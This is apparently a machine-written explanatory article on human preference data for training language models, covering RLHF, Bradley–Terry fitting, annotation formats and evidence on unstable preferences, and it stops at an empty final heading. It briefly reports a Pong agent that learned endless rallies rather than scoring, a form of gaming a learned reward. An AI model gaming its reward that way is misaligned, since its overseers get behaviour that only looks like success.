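# Using human preference data in machine learning: elicitation, aggregation and the limits of transfer

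## What is human preference data, and how is it used?

Human preference data consists of people's recorded judgments about which outputs of an AI model are better, or how good each output is. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these judgments to train models to give responses that people like and to rank finished models. The judgment is usually a pairwise comparison, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. An annotator is anyone who gives such judgments, from a paid contractor to a user who clicks on one of two answers.

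Most training on this data uses some version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first turn many comparisons into a scoring function, then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. Following a single comparison from the prompt to the trained model shows the assumptions behind each stage.

### Why people compare instead of writing a rule

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that brought RLHF to general-purpose language models, includes the sample prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Nobody can write a program that scores replies to this prompt, because career advice, unlike a mathematics problem, has no answer to check against. But a reader with two replies, say a list of five concrete steps (A) and a longer list of general encouragement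 (B), can usually say which is more useful.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, designed their method for tasks like these, where people recognize good behavior but cannot specify it and perhaps cannot demonstrate it. In their best-known example, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. The researchers watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After 900 choices, made in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

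They could have asked people to score each clip instead. They report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, though they don't quantify the difference. They also tested both methods with a program that replaced the people and judged clips by the task's true reward. On the robotics tasks, fitting comparisons worked much better than fitting scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better. Comparisons are thus a sensible default, partly because they are easier for people to give and partly because they can be easier to fit.

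### From a choice to a score

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and selected them with a screening test. The contractors first wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, to imitate them. The resulting model then produced several responses to each new prompt, and a contractor ranked four to nine of them. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

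In what follows, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response, $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ is the one the annotator rejected. The career example gives one record, $(x, y_w, y_l)$, in which $y_w$ is reply A and $y_l$ is reply B. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, $r(x, y)$. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model by removing the last layer, which predicts words, and training the rest to output a single score.

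The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Conversely, a 75% preference corresponds to a difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The model uses probabilities because annotators sometimes disagree. The contractors who labeled the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

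The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score has no meaning on its own. Adding 5 to the score of every response to the career prompt would change no prediction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves both the predicted choices and the best policy unchanged. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot establish that an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by their contractors scored zero on average.

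Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. Suppose the reward model currently puts reply A ahead of B by 1. If an annotator chooses A, that comparison adds a loss of 0.31; if the annotator chooses B, it adds 1.31. Now let four annotators judge the pair, three for A and one for B. The average loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.56 when A leads by 1.10 and 0.80 when A leads by 3. The minimum lies at 1.10, where the predicted share of choices for A matches the observed 75%.

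If all four choose A, the loss keeps falling as A's lead widens, so no finite lead is best. Christiano and colleagues included a penalty on large parameters in their fit, which keeps the lead finite. They also assumed a 10% chance that the annotator had answered at random, since people make some mistakes however much two clips differ. Under that assumption, no predicted preference can exceed 95%. When there are many responses and annotators disagree, the fit also behaves like a voting rule, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

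### From a score to a policy

The policy is the language model in training, seen as a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that gives each possible response a probability. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model that has learned to imitate written answers. RLHF then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

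The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's responses. The right-hand term is the KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for responses like the ones that annotators judged. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

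The solution has a simple form, in which each response's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Pretend that A and B are the only possible replies to the career prompt, that the reference policy gives A 20% of the time, and that A leads by 1.10. The odds of A start at 1 to 4. With $\beta = 1$ they triple, and A's share rises to 43%. With $\beta = 0.5$ they grow ninefold, to a share of 69%. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $3^{10}$, and the policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time, although one annotator in four preferred B. A modest majority among annotators can become near-certainty in the model's output, and the strength of the penalty decides how far this goes. (Halpern and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse quantity, so that in their formulas a large $\beta$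 means a weak penalty. Here a large $\beta$ always holds the policy close to the reference.)

Nobody can compute this solution directly for a real model, because that would require summing over every possible text. Developers approximate it with reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores instead of human labels.

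The results made the method standard. Contractors preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, though both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3.

Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the judgments at the start of training on the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, so it played endless rallies.

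Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It replaces $r(x,y)$ in the logistic loss with $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with the same theoretical optimum as RLHF.

### Where the method came from

The statistical methods for analyzing preference comparisons are much older than the machine learning models that now use them. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that each item produces a sensation that varies from one occasion to the next, and that a person comparing two items picks whichever produces the stronger sensation at the time. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952, for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. The Elo rating system used in chess is closely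 related, and predicts a player's chance of winning from the difference between the two players' ratings.

Christiano and colleagues combined this model with deep neural networks in 2017, for games and simulated robots. Other researchers soon applied the combination to narrow language tasks such as summarizing text. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the wide range of prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. They acknowledged that the preferences they had captured were mostly those of their contractors and of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions.

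### Who supplies the judgments now

Contractors, usually hired through specialist vendors, still provide much of the preference data. Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes a typical contract of about $500,000, under which the buyer throws out much of the first batches while the two sides settle what they want. Academic researchers recruit study participants. Ordinary users also contribute. ChatGPT has shown some of them two answers side by side, many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and visitors to public voting sites choose between answers from competing models.

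Two reports in September 2026 described the paid work in unusual detail. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on internal documents and a person who works with the prompts, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of candidate responses. The guides describe the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and contractors mark down flattery and replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as human-like.

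Contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past chatbot use, which can include where the person may live. OpenAI told Cox that it filters conversations for personal information before contractors see them, and it acknowledges that the filter can miss things. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the company did not answer when Cox asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after publication. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users who have switched the setting on.

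*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) appeared eight days later. Some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document, and the rules forbid them to use AI for the work. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about these projects said that people had lost their jobs for doing so, and one showed what appeared to be a termination letter. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They may not use automatic AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. OpenAI declined to comment. A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

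These few anonymous accounts do not establish how common the practice is, but the Bradley–Terry formula can roughly show how different kinds of bad labels would affect the results. A true preference of 75% corresponds to a score gap of 1.10. If a tenth of the labels are random, the observed preference falls to 72.5% and the fitted gap to 0.97. If a tenth are deliberately reversed, the preference falls to 70% and the gap to 0.85. Scattered carelessness or sabotage on that scale therefore shrinks the gap but does not change the order. Labels from a chatbot could do more harm because they may be biased in the same direction every time, and collecting more of them would reinforce that bias.

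### What human preferences are still for

Human judgments are now one training signal among several. On his weblog, the programmer Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that it updated GPT-4o using reinforcement learning on "reward signals from a variety of sources". Developers can do without an annotator where a program can check the answer, for example by verifying a proof or running tests on code. Such checks can also produce preference comparisons. Lambert gives the example of a request to describe the ocean in lowercase letters only. A developer samples one response with that constraint in the prompt and one without it, uses a few lines of code to confirm which response complies, and records that one as preferred. Lambert notes that in such narrow domains, pairs built this way can work better than pairs chosen by judging overall quality.

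A language model can also substitute for people in making comparisons, guided by written criteria. This reduces the number of human judgments, but people still have to choose the criteria. Halpern and colleagues make this point about Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges responses against a list of principles. The list is a compromise between people's preferences, and someone must decide what to do when two principles conflict.

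That leaves human preferences for questions with no checkable answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. The guides for Project Lily are consistent with this, since they cover warmth and flattery.

Using human preference data involves three steps, and each can fail. The first is elicitation, where an annotator's choice may reflect haste or the form of the question more than their actual preferences. The second is aggregation, where a single score has to represent people who disagree. The third is transfer, where developers apply the fitted score to new responses and prompts, and on behalf of people who were never asked, often long after the annotators have finished.

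## Does the way the question is asked change the answer?

An annotator with two replies to the career prompt can be asked to pick the better one, score each on its own, or write down what is wrong with them. In experiments, the verdict on the same pair often changes with the format.

### What each format records, and what it costs

A pairwise choice records which response an annotator preferred, but not by how much. If the form has no tie option, an annotator who sees no difference has to guess, and the guess is recorded as a preference. A tie option avoids this but complicates training, because the logistic loss requires each comparison to have a winner. Developers can drop the ties or use the statistician Roger Davidson's extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives ties their own probability, highest when the two scores are equal.

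In graded comparisons, people say which response is better and by how much. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, people could call a response "much better", "slightly better" or "about the same". Ten participants returned after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons. They favored the same response in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) they had first called "much better" and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) they had called "slightly better". These are too few comparisons to establish the gap, but the researchers kept only the "much better" judgments for testing models. *ResponseRank* (2025) lists other ways to ask for strength of preference, such as a slider or tiers with stated distances between them. Annotators can also give the price they would pay for the better response, but all of these methods add work.

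A single rating scores one response on its own, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The annotator has to decide what a 4 means and apply that meaning consistently. A ranking puts several responses in order. The pairwise comparisons it yields are not independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. When the pairs are compared separately, an annotator can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A written critique records reasons, which the other formats leave out, but the annotator has to write as well as read, and someone has to interpret the critique before it can become a score.

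Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) timed two of these formats in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on five qualities such as brush technique and composition. They rated the paintings from 1 to 5, took a two-day break, and then compared them in pairs. Across all fifteen experts, the ratings took about 7 hours and the comparisons about 108. Experts spent roughly 34 seconds on average on a painting and 42 on a pair, so the comparisons took longer mainly because there were more of them. The 50 paintings in each genre form 1,225 pairs, and each expert judged 612. Developers of language models avoid most of this work by comparing only a few responses to each prompt.

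### Ratings against comparisons

In *Peering Through Preferences*, an early direct test, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons of 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. They hired 26 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk at $18 an hour. Thirteen rated the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. The other thirteen compared the pairs and could choose a tie, but were asked to do so sparingly. The researchers told both groups to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgment. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three. They then converted the ratings into comparisons, so a response with a 5 beat one with a 4, and equal scores made a tie.

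The converted ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons for 59.4% of the pairs. GPT-3.5, which judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats, disagreed with itself for 58%. (The paper's running text swaps these two figures, but its tables add up only this way round.) Disagreement here covers quite different outcomes:

| Outcome | Human workers | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
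| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in the comparison only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

For people, the two formats gave different winners in 14.2% of all pairs. In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The tie was more often in the ratings, as expected when a coarse scale gives many responses the same number. Among pairs where both formats gave a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

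Different people filled in the two forms, so the format does not explain all of the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also found that, among workers who all made comparisons, a fourth worker matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the two formats agree 63.1% of the time. One person's answer is noisier than three people's combined, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but ordinary disagreement among people probably accounts for a good part of the 59.4%.

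Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people judge pairs of responses using both ratings and comparisons. The 33 annotators were recruited through a graduate computer science course, and the pairs came from 720 conversations in a public Anthropic dataset. They did the two tasks at different times, with the items reshuffled. The same annotator reached the same verdict in both formats 60% of the time and picked opposite winners 12% of the time. Two different annotators using the same format picked opposite winners for 14% of items with ratings and 19% with comparisons, so changing the format reversed slightly fewer answers than changing the annotator did. Some of the 12% is probably ordinary inconsistency, like the changes of mind in the three-day retest.

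### Why the formats diverge

One reason the two formats can produce different winners is that many of the responses were close in quality. Among the human judgments that Bansal and colleagues collected, the average gap in ratings was 1.58 points when both formats produced the same winner and 1.28 when they produced opposite ones. That difference is modest, and the researchers also suggest that people attend to different qualities in the two tasks. To explore this, they asked some workers to explain their answers.

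One prompt in that exercise asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about the word "peeling" and set a long list of rules. Neither response contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the second, a rambling story about two people and an orange, and one found the first "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated each response on its own checked it against the rules, and gave the first response 4, 4 and 5 and the story 2, 1 and 2. However, the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which raters reward dense responses and people making comparisons reward accuracy. The explanations are good evidence that criteria can shift with the format, but not of which way they shift.

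Seeing both responses together may matter as much as the scale. In a further test, annotators viewed the responses side by side and scored each from 1 to 7. For 58% of 500 pairs, the winner differed from the one implied by the separate ratings, although the scale was the same. Psychologists have found similar reversals when people first choose between two gambles and then put a price on each.

Annotators also disagree on different items depending on the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev counted the items on which two annotators were far apart, and the overlap between the formats was only about a quarter. With two annotators per item, chance strongly affects which items look contentious. Still, the items left after a developer removes contested comparisons from a dataset may not be easy to rate.

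### Training and testing in the same format

Bansal and colleagues then built a complete system from each format. They had too few human labels for training, so they fitted one reward model to GPT-3.5's ratings and another to its comparisons. Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and each system answered with the response its reward model scored highest. People judged these answers against those of an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons.

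When people compared responses directly, ordinary Alpaca responses beat the older model's 33.9% of the time. The win rate rose to 39.2% for the system built on ratings and 45.1% for the system built on comparisons. When people rated responses instead, the comparison-based system lost its advantage. It gained 4.3 points over ordinary Alpaca, while the ratings-based system gained 5.0.

The paper concludes that each format favors the system trained on it. For human ratings, the evidence is a gap of 0.7 percentage points, or about four prompts out of 553. The pattern is more convincing in a repeat with a different reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The ratings-based system had a higher win rate than the comparison-based system under ratings (47.7% against 42.0%) and a lower one under comparisons (43.9% against 47.3%). The pattern also appeared when the researchers converted the ratings into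 comparisons before training, so the type of loss function does not explain it.

A developer who trains and tests with comparisons may therefore report a larger improvement than ratings would show. This matters in practice because most chatbot users see one answer at a time, as raters do.

### Are comparisons more reliable?

The painting experts agreed more when they made comparisons than when they gave ratings. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking and correlated it with the panel's consensus ranking, where 1 means an identical order. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

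Differences in how the experts used the scale help to explain this. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme scores, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81% across experts, even though they could consult reference paintings for each score throughout. Comparisons remove this problem, but experts can still differ in other habits, such as how often they declare a tie, which ranged from never to about a quarter of the pairs.

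The comparisons also provided more data, because each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's pairs but received only one rating per quality. To make the formats more comparable, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. Agreement corrected for chance was then 0.37 for the direct comparisons and 0.31 for the converted ratings, so the comparisons still led, but by less. However, the experts had always rated the paintings first, so they already knew them when they made the comparisons.

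Dsouza and Kovatchev found that people agreed on the better chatbot response only slightly more when they compared responses than when they rated them, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.40 and 0.38 respectively. Comparisons therefore don't always give cleaner data. They seem most useful where people use a rating scale very differently from one another and where there is money for many judgments per item.

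### What only a rating supplies

A comparison measures only the difference between two replies' scores, so a pair of excellent replies can produce the same data as a pair of useless ones. Rating each reply can separate these cases.

Zhao and colleagues combined the formats to get both a reliable order and a meaningful level. As anchors, they chose a few paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. They then estimated a score $q$ for every painting from the comparisons, keeping the anchors close to their rated levels, and converted it to the five-point scale:

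$$\hat{s} = 1 + 4\,\sigma(aq + b)$$

They chose the constants $a$ and $b$ so that the anchors' scores would be close to their actual ratings. Suppose that three paintings have $q$ values of −1.10, 0 and 1.10. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, they score 2, 3 and 4. If the experts had thought less of all three paintings but compared them in the same way, the order of the $q$ values and the distances between them would not change, but matching the lower ratings would require a lower $b$. With $b = -1.10$, the same paintings score 1.4, 2 and 3.

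Anchors also made the results less dependent on the statistical method. Two ways of estimating $q$ gave final scores that differed by 0.16 points on average with anchors and 0.28 without them.

### How the wording changes what a choice means

Even within one format, the wording of the question can affect which mathematical model fits the answers. The main evidence comes from clips of behavior, like the backflips that Christiano and colleagues showed to people. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond instead to regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $c$ is

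$$\text{regret}(c) = V(\text{start}) - \big[R(c) + V(\text{end})\big]$$

where $R(c)$ is the reward collected during the clip and $V$ is the most reward obtainable from a given position onward.

For example, a vehicle might start five steps from its goal and lose one point per step. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Under the logistic formula, a regret difference of 4 gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

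Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and payoffs of a delivery game and analyzed 1,812 choices from 50 of them. The regret model predicted the choices better than the partial return model, with an average logistic loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would score 0.69. Neither model came close to predicting every choice, but assuming the wrong one can lead to false conclusions about what people want. For example, someone who prefers the clip with better decisions may reject a clip that shows a lottery win, and a program that assumes partial return would infer that the person dislikes winning.

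In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to shift people's answers toward either the partial return or the regret model by changing the question, with only nine people in each group. Compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" brought answers closer to partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly toward regret, but not significantly.

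Training had a stronger effect. People who learned to calculate a clip's partial return or regret gave answers that fitted the matching model significantly better. The effect carried over to a new game for partial return but not for regret, which is harder to compute. Showing participants each clip's partial return or regret also shifted their choices, although nobody told them to use the numbers. However, in the original game, the answers of people trained on partial return were comparatively poor for learning the reward, even though they fitted the matching model better.

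For single responses from a language model, the reward and regret models of choice largely coincide. Both responses start from the same prompt, so $V(\text{start})$ cancels, and if nothing follows them, $V(\text{end})$ is zero. The difference in regret is then the difference in reward. The two models can differ when annotators judge one stage of a longer task. A coding agent that spent the stage reading documentation will have written less code than one that started coding immediately, and an annotator might prefer either, depending on whether they are asked which agent has achieved more so far or which made better decisions.

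### AI judges have the same problem

When a language model judges responses, the format limits how finely its scores can separate them. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three models judge the same 15,406 responses in five formats to select the best response to each of 4,000 prompts as training data. When the models could only accept or reject, two or more responses tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts, and the choice between them was random. With a scale from 0 to 100, such ties still occurred on 40–47% of prompts.

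On the 0–100 scale, at least three-quarters of each judge's scores were multiples of five, and a few of the 101 values accounted for most of the scores. The researchers define the effective number of levels as 1 divided by the probability that two randomly drawn responses get the same score. For one judge that probability was 14.3%, so the scale was equivalent to 7 equally used levels. It was equivalent to about 8 and 10 levels for the other two judges, while a 1–5 scale was equivalent to between 3.3 and 4.2. These figures apply to judges that output their single most likely verdict. Averaging all possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities, would give finer scores.

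Comparing every pair of responses to a prompt left few ties for the best response, but it introduced a bias toward one position. When the two responses in a pair were identical, two judges called a tie at least 95% of the time. The third did so only 42% of the time and otherwise strongly favored the first position.

Gondara and colleagues also fine-tuned 66 small models, most of them on data that one judge had selected. Models trained on selected data generally beat those trained on random data, but no format clearly beat another, even though the selected responses differed largely between formats. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points in win rate, so smaller effects of format may exist.

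### Choosing a format

Comparisons work well for choosing between two similar responses or models, provided that the form has a tie option and each response appears equally often on each side. A developer needs ratings, preferably with reference examples for each score, to decide whether a response is good enough to show to users or whether a system handles legal questions worse than recipes. Rankings are efficient when there are many responses to the same prompt. Strength labels are worth the extra effort if the training method will use them or if the developer plans to discard slight preferences. Critiques are most useful on a small sample, where they can reveal that annotators are rewarding an entertaining story over one that follows the instructions. In a final evaluation, at least some of the judgments should use a format that was not used in training.

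## Do the answers express real preferences?

An annotator with no opinion about two replies can still pick one, and RLHF treats the pick as a preference the annotator already had. Survey researchers and psychologists began testing that assumption in the 1960s. They found that people sometimes answer without having an opinion, and sometimes form one only while answering.

### Answers without opinions

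*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) analyzed a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

People can change their minds in two years, so low stability alone doesn't show that they had no opinion. But answers from the first interview predicted those in the third just as well as answers from the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. Converse concluded that one group had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. If $s$ is the share with fixed opinions, the share who take the same side twice is

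$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

A result of 13 in 20 gives $s = 0.3$, so under this model only three people in ten had an opinion. The model almost perfectly fitted one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse thought a few people had really changed their minds on those.

Such answers are now called non-attitudes. Vague questions could also produce unstable answers, so Converse looked separately at people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers were much more stable, which suggests the questions worked for people who cared about the subject.

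An annotator comparing two replies to the career prompt has more information to base an answer on than someone asked about electric power. But annotators also judge whether a reply about a political dispute is neutral, or whether a technical question is dangerous, and many may never have thought about either issue.

### A preference that reverses

Random answering cannot explain the contradictions in Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. One student faced these two, with points that converted to money:

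| | Win | Lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1,600 points, 11 chances in 36 | 150 points, 25 chances in 36 | 385 |
| Bet B | 400 points, 35 chances in 36 | 100 points, 1 chance in 36 | 386 |

He chose B over A all three times. But when asked for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he named a higher price for A (500, 650 and 550 points) than for B (400 every time).

In a transcript of the interview that followed, Lichtenstein and Slovic show how he could lose points this way. He buys A for 550 points, swaps it for B because he prefers B, and sells B for 401, one point above his own price. He is left with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and the researcher can repeat the cycle. The student conceded that his answers were inconsistent, but he still said he would be happier playing B, and he wouldn't accept 399 points for A.

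His choices contradicted his prices, but he would have looked consistent if the researchers had repeated only one of the two tasks.

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 173 students judged imaginary bets, and 127 of them gave the long shot the higher price every time they had chosen the safer bet. They were not indifferent between the bets. On a four-point scale, students rated the strength of their preference for the safer bet at 3.10 on average when they later contradicted it and 3.06 when they didn't. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people setting a selling price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the chance of losing, while a choice between two bets offers no such starting point.

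They also tested whether carelessness could explain the reversals. Suppose that a share $p$ of people truly prefer the safer bet, and that people make random mistakes at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the first experiment, $p(1-p)$ would have to be 0.295, but it can never exceed 0.25. At the closest possible value, $p = 0.5$, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. But people chose the safer bet and put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of responses, and did the opposite in only 3.1%.

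### Preferences formed while answering

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, concluded from two decades of such experiments that people often form a preference while being questioned. Economists had tried hard to eliminate the reversals by raising the stakes, allowing people to express indifference and even running the sessions themselves, in case psychologists made participants behave oddly. The reversals persisted until researchers used markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which is usual in annotation work.

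The effect also appears outside gambling. In one experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programs with one number missing and filled in the value that would make them equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. According to Slovic, people choosing directly favor the option that is better on the most important attribute because that gives them an easy reason for their choice, while filling in a number forces them to weigh one attribute against the other.

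The wording of the options can also change the result. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people and a program with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, and 72% took the certain option. A second group read that 400 people would die under the same certain option, and 22% took it. Each student saw only one version, but if the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording.

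A clearer presentation can sometimes settle which option people prefer. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two money decisions at once, 73% picked a pair of options that was strictly worse than another available pair. When the researchers showed a new group the combined payoffs of each pair, all 86 people picked the better one. A preference formed on the spot can therefore still have some value, but it depends partly on how the question is asked.

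### Four kinds of annotation

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF. They argue that developers should establish whether annotations are preferences before deciding how to combine them, and they distinguish four kinds of response:

| Kind | What lies behind the answer | Main test | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Repeat the same item later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
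| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or careless reading | Change the order; look for high scores on obvious failures | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Check that it survives the other tests and fits answers to related items | Train on it |

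The categories have no sharp boundaries, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that stable preferences probably support many judgments, especially when one response is clearly better. They also note that these tests would miss differences in interpretation. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both can answer consistently, so a developer would need interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to notice the difference.

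### The same reply, scored twice

In the PRISM dataset, people talk to chatbots and score the replies on a 100-point scale. One person sent "Hello" on three occasions, got the same friendly greeting each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone scored identical replies from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting and a correct answer about burying a geocache that got 89 and 15. They considered another 14 to be constructed preferences, as when one person gave 87 and then 54 to an answer that avoided saying whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive. They classified four as measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt, and just one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

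These proportions don't apply to PRISM as a whole, because the researchers selected only cases that were already inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, so they predictably classified all 18 inconsistencies on such generic messages as non-attitudes. The scores for the greeting could also have come from a slip of the hand, or from a person scoring the conversation so far instead of the latest reply.

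The paper's wider estimates for PRISM are less useful. In the main text, 19.9% of similar pairs got scores at least 15 points apart, but a robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives 54.9%. The researchers matched pairs by prompt, and the replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the lower figure. A preference dataset should contain different scores for different replies to the same prompt.

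### The same request, worded differently

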